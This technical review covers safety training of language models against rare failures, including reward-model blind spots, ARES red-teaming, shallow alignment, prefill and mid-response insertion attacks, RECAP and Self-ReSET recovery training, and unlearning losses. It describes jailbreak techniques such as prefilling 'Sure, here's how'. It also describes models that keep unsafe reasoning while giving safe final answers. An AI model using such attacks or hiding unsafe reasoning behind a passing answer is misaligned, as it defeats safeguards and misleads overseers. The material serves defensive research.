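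Later models did better. The Decoder, citing the system card, reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts on an outside benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar ones by the $3/n$ rule. Attackers will also look for the scenarios that work rather than pick them at random.

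### When the reward model misses the harm

All of this assumes that training penalizes a failure once it samples one. Suppose the reward model can't read Roman numerals and scores right and wrong temperatures alike. In the two-outcome case, the push on a context's logit is

$$-w\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $w$ is the context's share of the training mix, $p$ is the failure rate within it, and $\Delta$ is the reward gap between a good answer and a failure. If $\Delta$ is zero, no number of extra prompts will help. If the reward model happens to prefer longer numerals, $\Delta$ may even be negative, and raising the share a thousandfold teaches the wrong temperatures a thousand times faster. A developer therefore has to check the reward model on a new context before adding it to the mix.

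Anthropic's preference model had a weakness of this kind. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to select transcripts of the fictional dilemmas for training, they got an even worse result than with the selection that had left the rate at 15%. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about proper behavior in that setting. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by grading with programs, but a program can't judge whether advice is manipulative.

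ARES tests and repairs both models. An attacker model builds prompts by combining a topic, an assumed identity, a goal and a persuasive tactic, and it writes one harmful and one safe answer to each. A separate judge scores the policy's own response for harm. The reward model scores the answers, and the combined result determines what to repair:

| Policy answers harmfully | Reward model penalizes the harm | What to repair |
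|---|---|---|
| No | No | Reward model |
| Yes | Yes | Policy |
| Yes | No | Both |

Combinations that succeed, and related ones, become more likely in later prompts. The developer first fine-tunes the reward model on the cases it scored incorrectly, together with general and look-alike data, and only then trains the policy against it. If the policy were trained first, it would learn from the same faulty scores that had allowed the harmful behavior.

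Liang and colleagues used a reward model with 4 billion parameters and collected 4,000 examples. Training on these examples raised the share of fully safe answers on the HarmBench test from 75% to 95%, compared with 88% after training on 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset. Wrong refusals rose from 7% to 10%. The process took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors, including nine hours to find the failures.

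Repairing only the policy, with 3,000 prompts and the original reward model, gave a HarmBench score of 86%. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 examples. Since the better result came from less data, this is good evidence that the original reward model had been limiting the policy.

A second round of attacks then found weaknesses in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. If requests like these make up one query in 100,000 and every remaining weakness produces a harmful answer, they would add about 4 in ten million to the overall failure rate. The true contribution could be much higher, because the attacker uses a fixed list of topics and tactics and tests only single messages without tools.

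Liang and colleagues argue that most of the remaining cases are ambiguous and that removing them would make the model refuse too often. They base this on reading the cases, not on another round of training. Both the search and the safety scores depend on automated judges. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This agreement makes the measured improvement credible for the attacks ARES can generate.

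## Training from bad beginnings

Adversarial prompts help when the right prompt makes a failure common, but they help much less when the failure depends on how the model happens to begin its response. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request almost every time, but opens with "Sure, here's how" once in 10,000 rollouts and completes the harmful answer in 95% of those cases. Its failure rate on that request is 95 in a million.

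Let $p_1$ be the probability of the bad opening and $p_2$ the probability of a harmful completion after it, so that $p=p_1p_2$. If each has its own logit, training pushes the opening's logit by $-p_1(1-p_1)p_2$, or about −0.000095, and the completion's logit by $-p_1p_2(1-p_2)$, or about −0.000005. The push on the completion is twenty times weaker, and it weakens further as the opening becomes rarer. By the time training has made the opening a thousand times rarer, $p_2$ has fallen only from 95% to about 93%.

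That 93% matters whenever the opening becomes common again. A user can ask the model to start with "Sure, here's how", and anyone who runs an open model can prefill those words.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues described this weakness in 2024 and called it shallow safety alignment. They found that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the model's first few output tokens, according to the summary in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Even a base model without safety training tends to continue a refusal if given the first words, so training can produce complete refusals by changing little more than the opening.

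Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured how much safety training changed the predictions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on harmful requests. The KL divergence between the base and safety-trained models' next-token probabilities was about 1.8 at the start of a response and about 0.5 later on. Prefilling four tokens of the response made the safety-trained model comply in 47.5% of attacks.

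A base model may already continue a refusal well, so the low divergence later in the response isn't a fault in itself. The prefill result is better evidence of a problem because it shows what the model does after a bad beginning.

### Young's account of the gradient

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (2026), Young derives how much each position in a response contributes to the gradient of expected harm. The argument has four steps:

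1. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the complete response, given its first $t$ tokens. In the example, $H_t$ is 0.000095 before the response begins, 0.95 after "Sure, here's how", and about zero after a refusal.
2. Each new token changes $H_t$ by some amount. These changes add up to the difference between the response's actual harm and the average harm. At any position, the change averages zero over the tokens the policy might choose.
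3. The policy gradient multiplies the actual harm by the *score function* at each position, which is the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. Changes from earlier tokens drop out because the score function averages zero. Changes from later tokens drop out because they average zero whichever token the policy chooses here.
4. Only the change at the position itself remains, which gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(H_t,\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

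The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more likely also lead to more harm. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and this position contributes nothing. Young calls the last position that still affects the harm the *harm horizon*, and concludes that standard training cannot teach a model to recover after it, however good the optimizer is.

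This theorem doesn't explain why the 95% in the example persists. After "Sure, here's how", the model recovers one time in 20, so its next choice matters a great deal. If we treat complying and recovering as a single choice, the covariance is $p_2(1-p_2)$, or 0.0475. The gradient is tiny because the outer average, $\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}$, multiplies this covariance by the one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the opening.

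The formula therefore separates causes that need different data:

| Why training leaves the completion alone | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The policy seldom reaches the bad opening | Rollouts that start from it |
| The policy reaches it but almost never recovers | Examples of recovery from another source |
| The reward is equally low whether or not the policy recovers | A reward that gives credit for recovery |

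Young's covariance is exactly zero only in the last row. A language model gives every token some probability, so the covariance can be exactly zero only if the score ignores everything after a certain point. A judge that fails any response containing "Sure, here's how" would do this, because a refusal in the next sentence would not raise the score. When the policy recovers very rarely, the covariance is small but not zero.

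Young also notes that a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening can change later tokens. The paper argues that these side effects are unrelated to harm, but the proof assumes that the opening already determines how harmful the response is. If recovering later in the response would still reduce the harm, what the model learns about refusing could carry over to that recovery.

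Young proposes creating a gradient at every position by penalizing the model for failing to produce recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", after harmful prefixes. Beyond the horizon, the ideal policy's log-odds of recovery then rise by the size of the penalty. A penalty of 7 would raise a 0.1% probability of recovery to 52%. If that penalty shrinks by 10% with each token, it is 0.85 at the 21st token and raises the same 0.1% probability to only 0.2%. The paper contains no experiments. A list of recovery words is also a crude measure, since "Sorry" can introduce harmful advice too.

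### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's confidence rather than to the reward. They use the term *autoregressive consistency* for a model's tendency to continue whatever response it has begun. This tendency keeps ordinary answers coherent, but it also makes the model continue harmful ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus that token's probability. It is 0.99 for the first word of a refusal if that word has a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for a later word that has a probability of 99% because the refusal is already under way. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the base model is nearly certain of all the later tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early ones.

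Their measurements support a milder version of this. In two Llama models, they report that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the push is still half its maximum, and a long refusal has many later tokens. Confidence can therefore explain why training favors the opening, but probably not why the rest of the response hardly changes.

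Bach and colleagues offer another explanation, that the training signal weakens at later positions because those tokens depend on a longer context and affect fewer predictions after them. On their account, training stops too early, while Young's account implies that training longer with the same objective wouldn't help. The two accounts also concern partly different methods. Young analyzes a single harm score for the whole response, but supervised fine-tuning on refusals has a target at every token, so a harm horizon can't explain shallow results from that method.

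The accounts also differ on whether extending safe behavior further into the response is enough. Lyu and colleagues argue that it is not. They gave models a harmful request and the start of a refusal, then inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued with harmful text more than 75% of the time.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways. One used ordinary refusals. Another followed Qi and colleagues' remedy, in which the model learns to refuse after the first tokens of a harmful answer. The last inserted 50 harmful tokens at 32 random points in a refusal, selected the point where the model most favored continuing the harm, and trained it to refuse from there. These are the attack success rates:

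| Training examples | Harmful start, 25 tokens | Harmful start, 100 tokens | Harmful insertion, 25 tokens | Harmful insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Recovery learned at the start of a response carried over only partly to later positions, which is a good reason to vary where the bad text appears. The partial carryover doesn't prove that autoregressive consistency is the cause, because ordinary training also almost never includes refusals with harmful text in the middle.

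### Rewarding recovery

The same idea works in reinforcement learning:

1. Write or sample a bad beginning and use it as a prefill.
2. Let the policy generate a group of continuations.
3. Score each one by whether the model recovered.
4. Update only the tokens after the prefill.

The policy didn't generate the prefill tokens, so the policy loss should exclude them. If the reward for a good recovery were also applied to those tokens, training could make the bad opening more likely.

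In the two-logit example, starting every rollout from the bad opening changes the push on the completion to $-p_2(1-p_2)$, which is 10,000 times stronger than before. Lowering $p_2$ from 95% to 1% then takes about 133 units of training. This reduces the failure rate to one in a million if the opening stays as rare as it was. Reaching that rate by making the opening rarer would take nearly a million units.

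As with adversarial prompts, the policy has to succeed sometimes. When $p_2$ is 99.9%, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight contain a recovery, so the developer should first fine-tune the model on some written recoveries.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, first released in 2025, revised August 2026) applies this method to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before their answer. Its version, called RECAP, puts the bad beginning in the chain of thought.

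In a preliminary test, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests. When it had to continue from the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning, the share fell to 35%.

RECAP's training set had 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless but easy to mistake for harmful, and 3,000 were mathematics problems. Half of the prompts in the first two groups received a prefill of up to 500 words, and the mathematics problems received none.

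The prefills for harmful prompts came from a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training. The researchers sampled five chains of thought per prompt and kept one that a classifier labeled unsafe, or the least safe one if none were labeled unsafe. For harmless prompts, they fine-tuned the same model to be overcautious and used its reasons for refusing as prefills. A policy that just followed its prefills would therefore help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, and earn low rewards for both.

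They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one based on Qwen (14 billion). They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with dynamic sampling, and generated 16 rollouts per prompt. The safety reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could receive the full reward despite the bad reasoning in its prefill.

### What RECAP achieved

The comparison that isolates the prefills is with DAPO on the same prompts without them. These are the percentages of safe answers, or of helpful answers in the last two rows:

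| Test | Llama 8B, DAPO → RECAP | Qwen 14B, DAPO → RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 96.8 → 99.7 | 99.0 → 99.0 |
| StrongReject with unsafe prefills | 79.2 → 98.7 | 80.5 → 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 72.9 → 88.8 | 77.6 → 91.7 |
| Fortress | 68.9 → 86.8 | 67.9 → 80.2 |
| XSTest (harmless) | 78.0 → 91.9 | 96.8 → 96.8 |
| Fortress (harmless) | 82.8 → 91.8 | 95.0 → 97.6 |

Peng and colleagues report average relative gains of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness. In percentage points, the average gains are 10.0, 15.1 and 6.4.

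The figure for direct requests is also misleading because it combines the first two rows. The average gain was 18.5 points with unsafe prefills but only 1.4 without them, where ordinary training had already brought scores close to 100%. The jailbreak results are more impressive because those tests used no prefills, so learning to recover from another model's bad reasoning also helped with disguised harmful requests. Three human annotators checked 250 answers to StrongReject and WildJailbreak prompts and rated 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82.0% of DAPO's.

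Ordinary DAPO also taught some recovery, raising the Llama model's score under unsafe prefills from 45% to 79%. This seems to contradict Young's prediction that standard training adds no ability to recover, but the untrained model gave harmful answers to 42% of the StrongReject requests even without prefills, so DAPO probably sampled plenty of unsafe reasoning. A policy that begins badly once in 10,000 rollouts would get far less practice at recovering.

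Even when attackers told the RECAP-trained model to ignore its previous reasoning and inserted the unsafe text again, for three rounds in all, it gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 70% for DAPO. RECAP didn't reduce accuracy in mathematics, and responses were about as long as before.

These tests are too small to measure a rare failure, but they show that training from prefills can greatly reduce $p_2$. A developer still has to estimate how often the policy reaches a bad beginning to know how much this changes the overall failure rate.

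### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

Rewarding only the final answer lets the policy delay its recovery. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, retrained an 8-billion-parameter model with RECAP. Under unsafe prefills, 99.4% of its answers were safe, but only 57.8% of its chains of thought contained a sentence in which the model recognized the harm and turned away from it, compared with about 53% for the model without RECAP training.

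This fits Young's formula. If the model can still refuse when it reaches the answer, the reasoning before the answer has little effect on the expected harm and gets little training signal. That may be acceptable if nobody sees the reasoning, but not if users can read it.

Zhou and colleagues therefore gave half of the reward for the final answer and half for the reasoning. The reasoning earned more credit the earlier the model recognized the harm. The share of chains of thought in which the model recognized the harm rose to 75.1%, while the share of safe answers fell slightly, to 97.4%. They also found that adding prefills to their own method improved its results under prefills but worsened them on ordinary prompts.

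### How many prefills, and how long

If a share $\alpha$ of rollouts starts from the bad opening, the training signal on the completion is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, and the signal on the opening is proportional to $1-\alpha$. If every rollout starts from the bad opening ($\alpha=1$), the model gets no practice in beginning well. When the model naturally produces an opening once in 10,000 rollouts, starting even 1% of rollouts from it would make it appear about a hundred times more often.

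Peng and colleagues trained the Llama model with prefills on 25% to 100% of the harmful prompts. Every share produced safer answers than training without prefills, but as the share grew, safety rose and then declined. When every harmful prompt had a prefill, the model didn't learn to start safe reasoning by itself. Larger shares also made it refuse more harmless requests, though these runs left out the overcautious prefills, which might have prevented the extra refusals. The researchers chose 50% as the best compromise. Shares below 25% remain untested, but they might be enough to correct one known opening.

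Lengthening the prefill from 100 to 500 words generally improved safety without reducing helpfulness. At 700 words, both declined. A longer prefill gives the model more bad reasoning to overcome, but a very long one may make recovery too difficult or teach the model to rely on the text it receives.

The prefills also have to contain unsafe reasoning. When the researchers used safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no prefills. It could earn a high reward by continuing the safe reasoning, so it learned little about correcting a mistake.

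### Learning from the policy's own bad beginnings

RECAP uses a fixed set of bad beginnings, taken from other models before training. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects them from the policy during training. A second model reads each chain of thought token by token and flags where it becomes unsafe. To guard against isolated false alarms, the method counts only two consecutive flags as an error. It then cuts the text at the first flag and stores everything up to that point.

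Later rollouts start from these stored beginnings whenever any are available, and from ordinary prompts otherwise. When the store is full, new entries replace the oldest, so the examples reflect the policy's recent behavior. The method doesn't store errors from rollouts that began with a stored error, because errors could then accumulate.

The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and compared the results with DAPO and RECAP. These are the average percentages of safe answers across four jailbreak tests:

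| Model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 75 | 78 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 86 | 91 | 94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82 | 80 | 92 |

Self-ReSET did best on all three, with no noticeable loss in mathematics and few unnecessary refusals. Its advantage was largest when the unsafe reasoning was hard to recognize. In one test, where the reasoning gradually made a harmful request look acceptable, the distilled Llama model recovered 37% of the time after Self-ReSET, 10.5% after RECAP and 1% after DAPO. On direct harmful requests, the methods' results were much closer, and Self-ReSET sometimes did slightly worse than DAPO.

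### When borrowed beginnings are good enough

The two teams disagree about whether prefills written by another model help. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with prefills from either a Qwen or a Llama model. Safety on WildJailbreak was about 90% in both cases, compared with 81% for DAPO. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from such prefills on the larger Qwen3 8B, where RECAP scored 80% on the same test and DAPO scored 83%.

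Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed prefills help less as models get better at reasoning, because the prefills differ more from the models' own mistakes. The teams also used different training prompts, and possibly different rewards. When Peng and colleagues replaced their graded safety reward with a pass/fail one, RECAP's gain on WildJailbreak fell from 16 points to 9.

Borrowed beginnings probably work well when the harm is obvious, since recovering from one openly dangerous plan is much like recovering from another. They are less suitable when the policy's own bad beginnings look innocent. For example, practice recovering from bomb-making instructions is unlikely to teach a policy to correct itself after falsely writing "I saw it last night" in a film review. A developer can check this by keeping a few of the policy's own bad beginnings out of training, forcing the trained policy to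 continue from them, and comparing its recovery rate with the rate on borrowed beginnings.

Self-ReSET has the opposite weakness, because it can store a bad beginning only after the policy produces one. With 3,000 prompts and eight rollouts for each, a beginning with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about two or three times, so nearly all the training would be on ordinary prompts. The method suits models that still fail often. For a rare failure, a developer has to get beginnings from a proposal model, an earlier version of the policy or reported incidents.

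A developer who already knows the opening, as in the film example, doesn't need either method's collection process. They can use "I saw it last night" as the prefill for questions about many different films. The model invents a cinema trip four times out of five after this opening, so 83% of groups of eight would contain both good and bad continuations. The reward should favor replies that correct the false start and then help with the question. The training mix should also include stories in which a character says the same words, and reward the model for continuing them normally, so that it doesn't learn to interrupt fiction with a correction.

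## Lowering the probability of a known bad output

Sometimes a developer has the complete bad output, perhaps from a user's complaint, and can train against that text without waiting for the policy to produce it again. But some losses barely lower the probability of a rare output, and others change the policy so much that its good outputs get worse.

### How hard each loss pushes

Return to the two-outcome case, where $z$ is the logit of an insult and $p$ its probability, and suppose the developer supplies the insult at every update. The *unlikelihood loss* is

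$$-\log(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p$. The push therefore never exceeds 1, but for an insult with probability one in a million it is only a millionth, the same as the average push from ordinary on-policy training. The failure rate therefore follows the $1/t$ law again, even when every update includes an example of the insult.

The developer could instead minimize $\log p$, as RePULSe does for the bad answers it finds. This is called *gradient ascent* because it increases the loss that supervised fine-tuning decreases. Its push of $1-p$ makes $p$ fall exponentially, but $\log p$ has no lower limit, so training can keep damaging the good answers after the insult has become too rare to matter.

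*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a compromise. Its authors designed it for *unlearning*, which means removing particular text or knowledge from a trained model. They took the DPO loss and dropped the term for the preferred answer, which leaves

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same output. This loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits that lower bound with making unlearning more stable. With $u=(p/p_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, the push on $z$ is

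$$\frac{2u}{1+u}\,(1-p)$$

At the start $u$ is 1, so the push equals that of gradient ascent, however rare the output is. It fades as $p$ drops below its starting value, more slowly when $\beta$ is small. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss turns into gradient ascent.

DPO keeps the preferred answer $y^+$ alongside the rejected answer $y^-$:

$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

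If $a$ is the value of the sigmoid in the DPO loss, DPO pushes down the log-probability of the rejected answer with strength $\beta(1-a)$. This strength is $\beta/2$ at the start of training and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens. When a polite recipe is the only alternative to the insult, DPO pushes almost exactly $\beta/2$ times as hard as negative preference optimization, and a higher learning rate compensates for the difference.

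Suppose the reference model insults one user in 1,000 and the developer wants to reach one in a million:

| Loss | Push at the start | Push at the end | Units of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 999,000 |
| $\log p$ | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Negative preference optimization, $\beta=0.1$ | 1 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Negative preference optimization, $\beta=0.9$ | 1 | 0.004 | 281 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.03 | 169 |

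The value of 0.9 is the default given in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). A smaller $\beta$ makes more sense for a rare failure, since the developer wants to reduce its probability by several orders of magnitude.

### One unlikely token and three likely ones

Real outputs have many tokens, and a rare output can consist mostly of likely ones. Suppose the policy ends a recipe with "Only idiots cook pancakes" once in about 10,000 rollouts. The word "Only" has a probability of one in 5,000 at that point, but each later word is likely once the earlier ones are there. These are the pushes on each token's logit:

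| | Only | idiots | cook | pancakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0002 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unlikelihood, applied to each token | 0.0002 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unlikelihood, applied to the whole output | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| $\log p$ | 0.9998 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Negative preference optimization starts with the same pushes as $\log p$, and DPO with the same pushes times $\beta/2$.

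Practitioners normally apply unlikelihood to each token, which has a large effect in this example. If each word is a separate two-outcome choice, ten units of training reduce the last three probabilities to between 12% and 14% and make the sentence about 240 times rarer, but "Only" stays as likely as before. Token-level unlikelihood therefore changes what the policy does after a bad beginning, while minimizing $\log p$ mainly makes the beginning rarer.

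However, unlikelihood pushes hardest on "pancakes", which is a perfectly good word in a pancake recipe. It may also shift probability from "idiots" to "fools", which would make this sentence rarer without making insults rarer.

### Tests of unlikelihood

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalized tokens that had already appeared in the context, while continuing to train on the correct next token. In a second version, they had the model write continuations and penalized the repeated phrases in them, which substantially reduced repetition in under 1,500 updates.

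Unlikelihood loss works well against repetition because the unwanted tokens are likely, but it adds little for a rare token. Supervised fine-tuning already pushes down every wrong token in proportion to its probability, so the gradient on the logit of a one-in-a-million token is one millionth. Adding unlikelihood loss with equal weight raises that to two millionths.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied unlikelihood training to contradictions, such as a speaker saying "I love running" just after saying the opposite. They trained a dialogue model on consistent replies with the ordinary loss and on contradictory replies with the unlikelihood loss. They measured *perplexity*, the inverse of the average probability per token, so a higher value means a less likely sentence.

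| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions, sentence pairs | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Neutral reply likelier than contradiction, sentence pairs | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity of contradictions, full dialogues | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Neutral reply likelier than contradiction, full dialogues | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity of ordinary dialogue, model trained on sentence pairs | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The change makes a ten-token contradiction about ten trillion times less likely on sentence pairs, but only about 300 times less likely on full dialogues. Some consistent replies also became less likely, with the perplexity of one group rising from 17.5 to 26.6 on sentence pairs. The contradictions were common to begin with, and the researchers scored sentences they supplied instead of counting contradictions in the model's own replies.

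In an early safety application, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), He and Glass used a related negative loss to train dialogue models not to give malicious responses. They tested whether the training generalized to a separate list of malicious responses. Later work applied unlikelihood to problems other than safety. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) lists uses in document retrieval, negation and dialogue about images, and uses the loss to keep a translation model from translating into the wrong language.

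The evidence on rare harms is therefore thin. None of these experiments shows that unlikelihood training can lower the rate of a harmful behavior from, say, one in 100,000 to one in a million.

### Negative Self-Distillation

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) revives unlikelihood for reasoning models and shows what goes wrong with very likely tokens. A model writes an instruction that would make it solve a mathematics problem carelessly. The same model, given that instruction, serves as a "negative teacher", and training moves the model away from the tokens this teacher favors.

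Plain unlikelihood is risky here because most tokens in a solution, such as punctuation, are nearly certain. The loss is 9.2 for a token with a probability of 99.99% and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The gradient on the token's logit is $p$, so it never exceeds 1, as Pei and colleagues' own derivation shows, although they warn of exploding losses and gradients. The more serious problem is that the gradient is largest for the most certain tokens, and one solution can contain thousands of them.

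They made three changes:

1. They replaced the loss with $1/(2-p)$. Its push is $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which peaks at 0.125 when $p$ is two thirds and returns to zero as $p$ approaches 1.
2. They weighted each token by how much the careless instruction raises its probability, with a weight of zero if the instruction doesn't raise it.
3. They added a weak KL penalty toward the original model. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at around the 120th update.

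Across seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Tokens that affect only style still got 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight on average as tokens that carry the reasoning, compared with 5.4 times as much under a standard self-distillation method.

The experiments didn't involve harmful behavior, but the token weights could help reduce it. Suppose an instruction to be rude raises the probability of "Only" from one in 5,000 to 10% and leaves "pancakes" at 90%. The method would select "Only" and spare "pancakes". But its loss would hardly lower the probability of "Only", because for rare tokens the bounded version pushes a quarter as hard as plain unlikelihood. With the weight included, the push is about 5 in a million. A developer could instead use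 the same weights with negative preference optimization, although Pei and colleagues didn't test this.

### The squeezing effect

Losses that push hard on rare outputs have a side effect, because probabilities must still sum to one. When gradient ascent lowers the logit of one output, it also raises the logit of every other output in proportion to that output's probability. The likeliest output gains the most. Here is one unit of gradient ascent against an insult, if each kind of output has its own logit:

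| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good recipe | 90% | 95.3% |
| Mediocre recipe | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| Unusual but excellent recipe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Insult | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,300,000 |

The update took less than a millionth of the total probability from the insult but moved more than five percentage points between the other outputs. Ren (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis based partly on work with Danica Sutherland. In a simplified model where only the last layer learns, the penalized output always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other outputs always becomes more likely. The remaining outputs tend to lose probability.

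The effect is stronger for rarer targets. In the example, the ratio of good to mediocre recipes grew 2.2-fold. If the insult had started at 50%, with the rest in the same proportions, the ratio would have grown only 1.5-fold. Unlikelihood training causes hardly any squeezing when the target is rare, but only because its gradient is then very small.

Squeezing can even help, since insults that nobody collected also became 2.3 times rarer. But unusual good answers become rarer at the same rate, and after repeated updates the model produces little besides its most likely output. If that output is harmful, squeezing makes it more common.

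Ren found signs of squeezing in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. During DPO on a fixed dataset, nearly every response the researchers tracked became steadily less likely, including the preferred responses and random text, while the probability of the models' most likely token at each position kept rising. Some of the trained models got stuck repeating phrases such as "thank you for using me".

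In a single update, DPO's preferred answer can cancel the squeezing from the rejected answer, but only while both answers follow exactly the same context. Once the answers diverge, each rejected token squeezes a distribution that the preferred answer doesn't act on, and the effects add up over the dataset.

### When probability moves to harmful answers

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) describes a related problem called *likelihood displacement*, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely even though the DPO loss improves. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The lost probability moves to other answers, which can be worse than either of the two.

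In experiments that trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, using DPO to teach OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to as low as 1%. Much of that probability went to "Yes". A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, their vectors have much in common that cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or even opposite word.

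The same thing happened in safety training whose only goal was refusal. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each give two answers to each unsafe request, labeled refusals as better than other answers, and used a reward model to break ties. The models were already fairly safe, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

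This is a serious warning for anyone mining rare failures, because the worst of several rollouts is usually just a weaker good answer. Training against a clumsy refusal can make compliance more likely. The researchers developed a score to find such pairs, which compares the model's internal states (its *hidden embeddings*) on the two answers:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\;\sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

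Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred and rejected answers. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. For filtering, they adjusted the score for length, because longer rejected answers otherwise tend to score higher.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Human-labeled pairs from a varied set of models caused no displacement either.

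### When both answers move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when a penalized answer can become more likely. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small DPO update, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\propto\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-)\propto\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2$$

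The inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ measures how much raising the probability of one answer also raises that of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Suppose it is 1.5. If the squared lengths of $g^+$ and $g^-$ are 1 and 4, the changes for the good and bad answers are −0.5 and −2.5, so both become less likely. If the squared lengths are 4 and 1, the changes are +2.5 and +0.5, so training makes the bad answer more likely. The loss falls in both cases because the gap between the answers widens by 2.

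When trained to summarize online posts, Llama-3 8B became less likely to produce both the preferred and the rejected summaries, while Mistral 7B became more likely to produce both toward the end of training.

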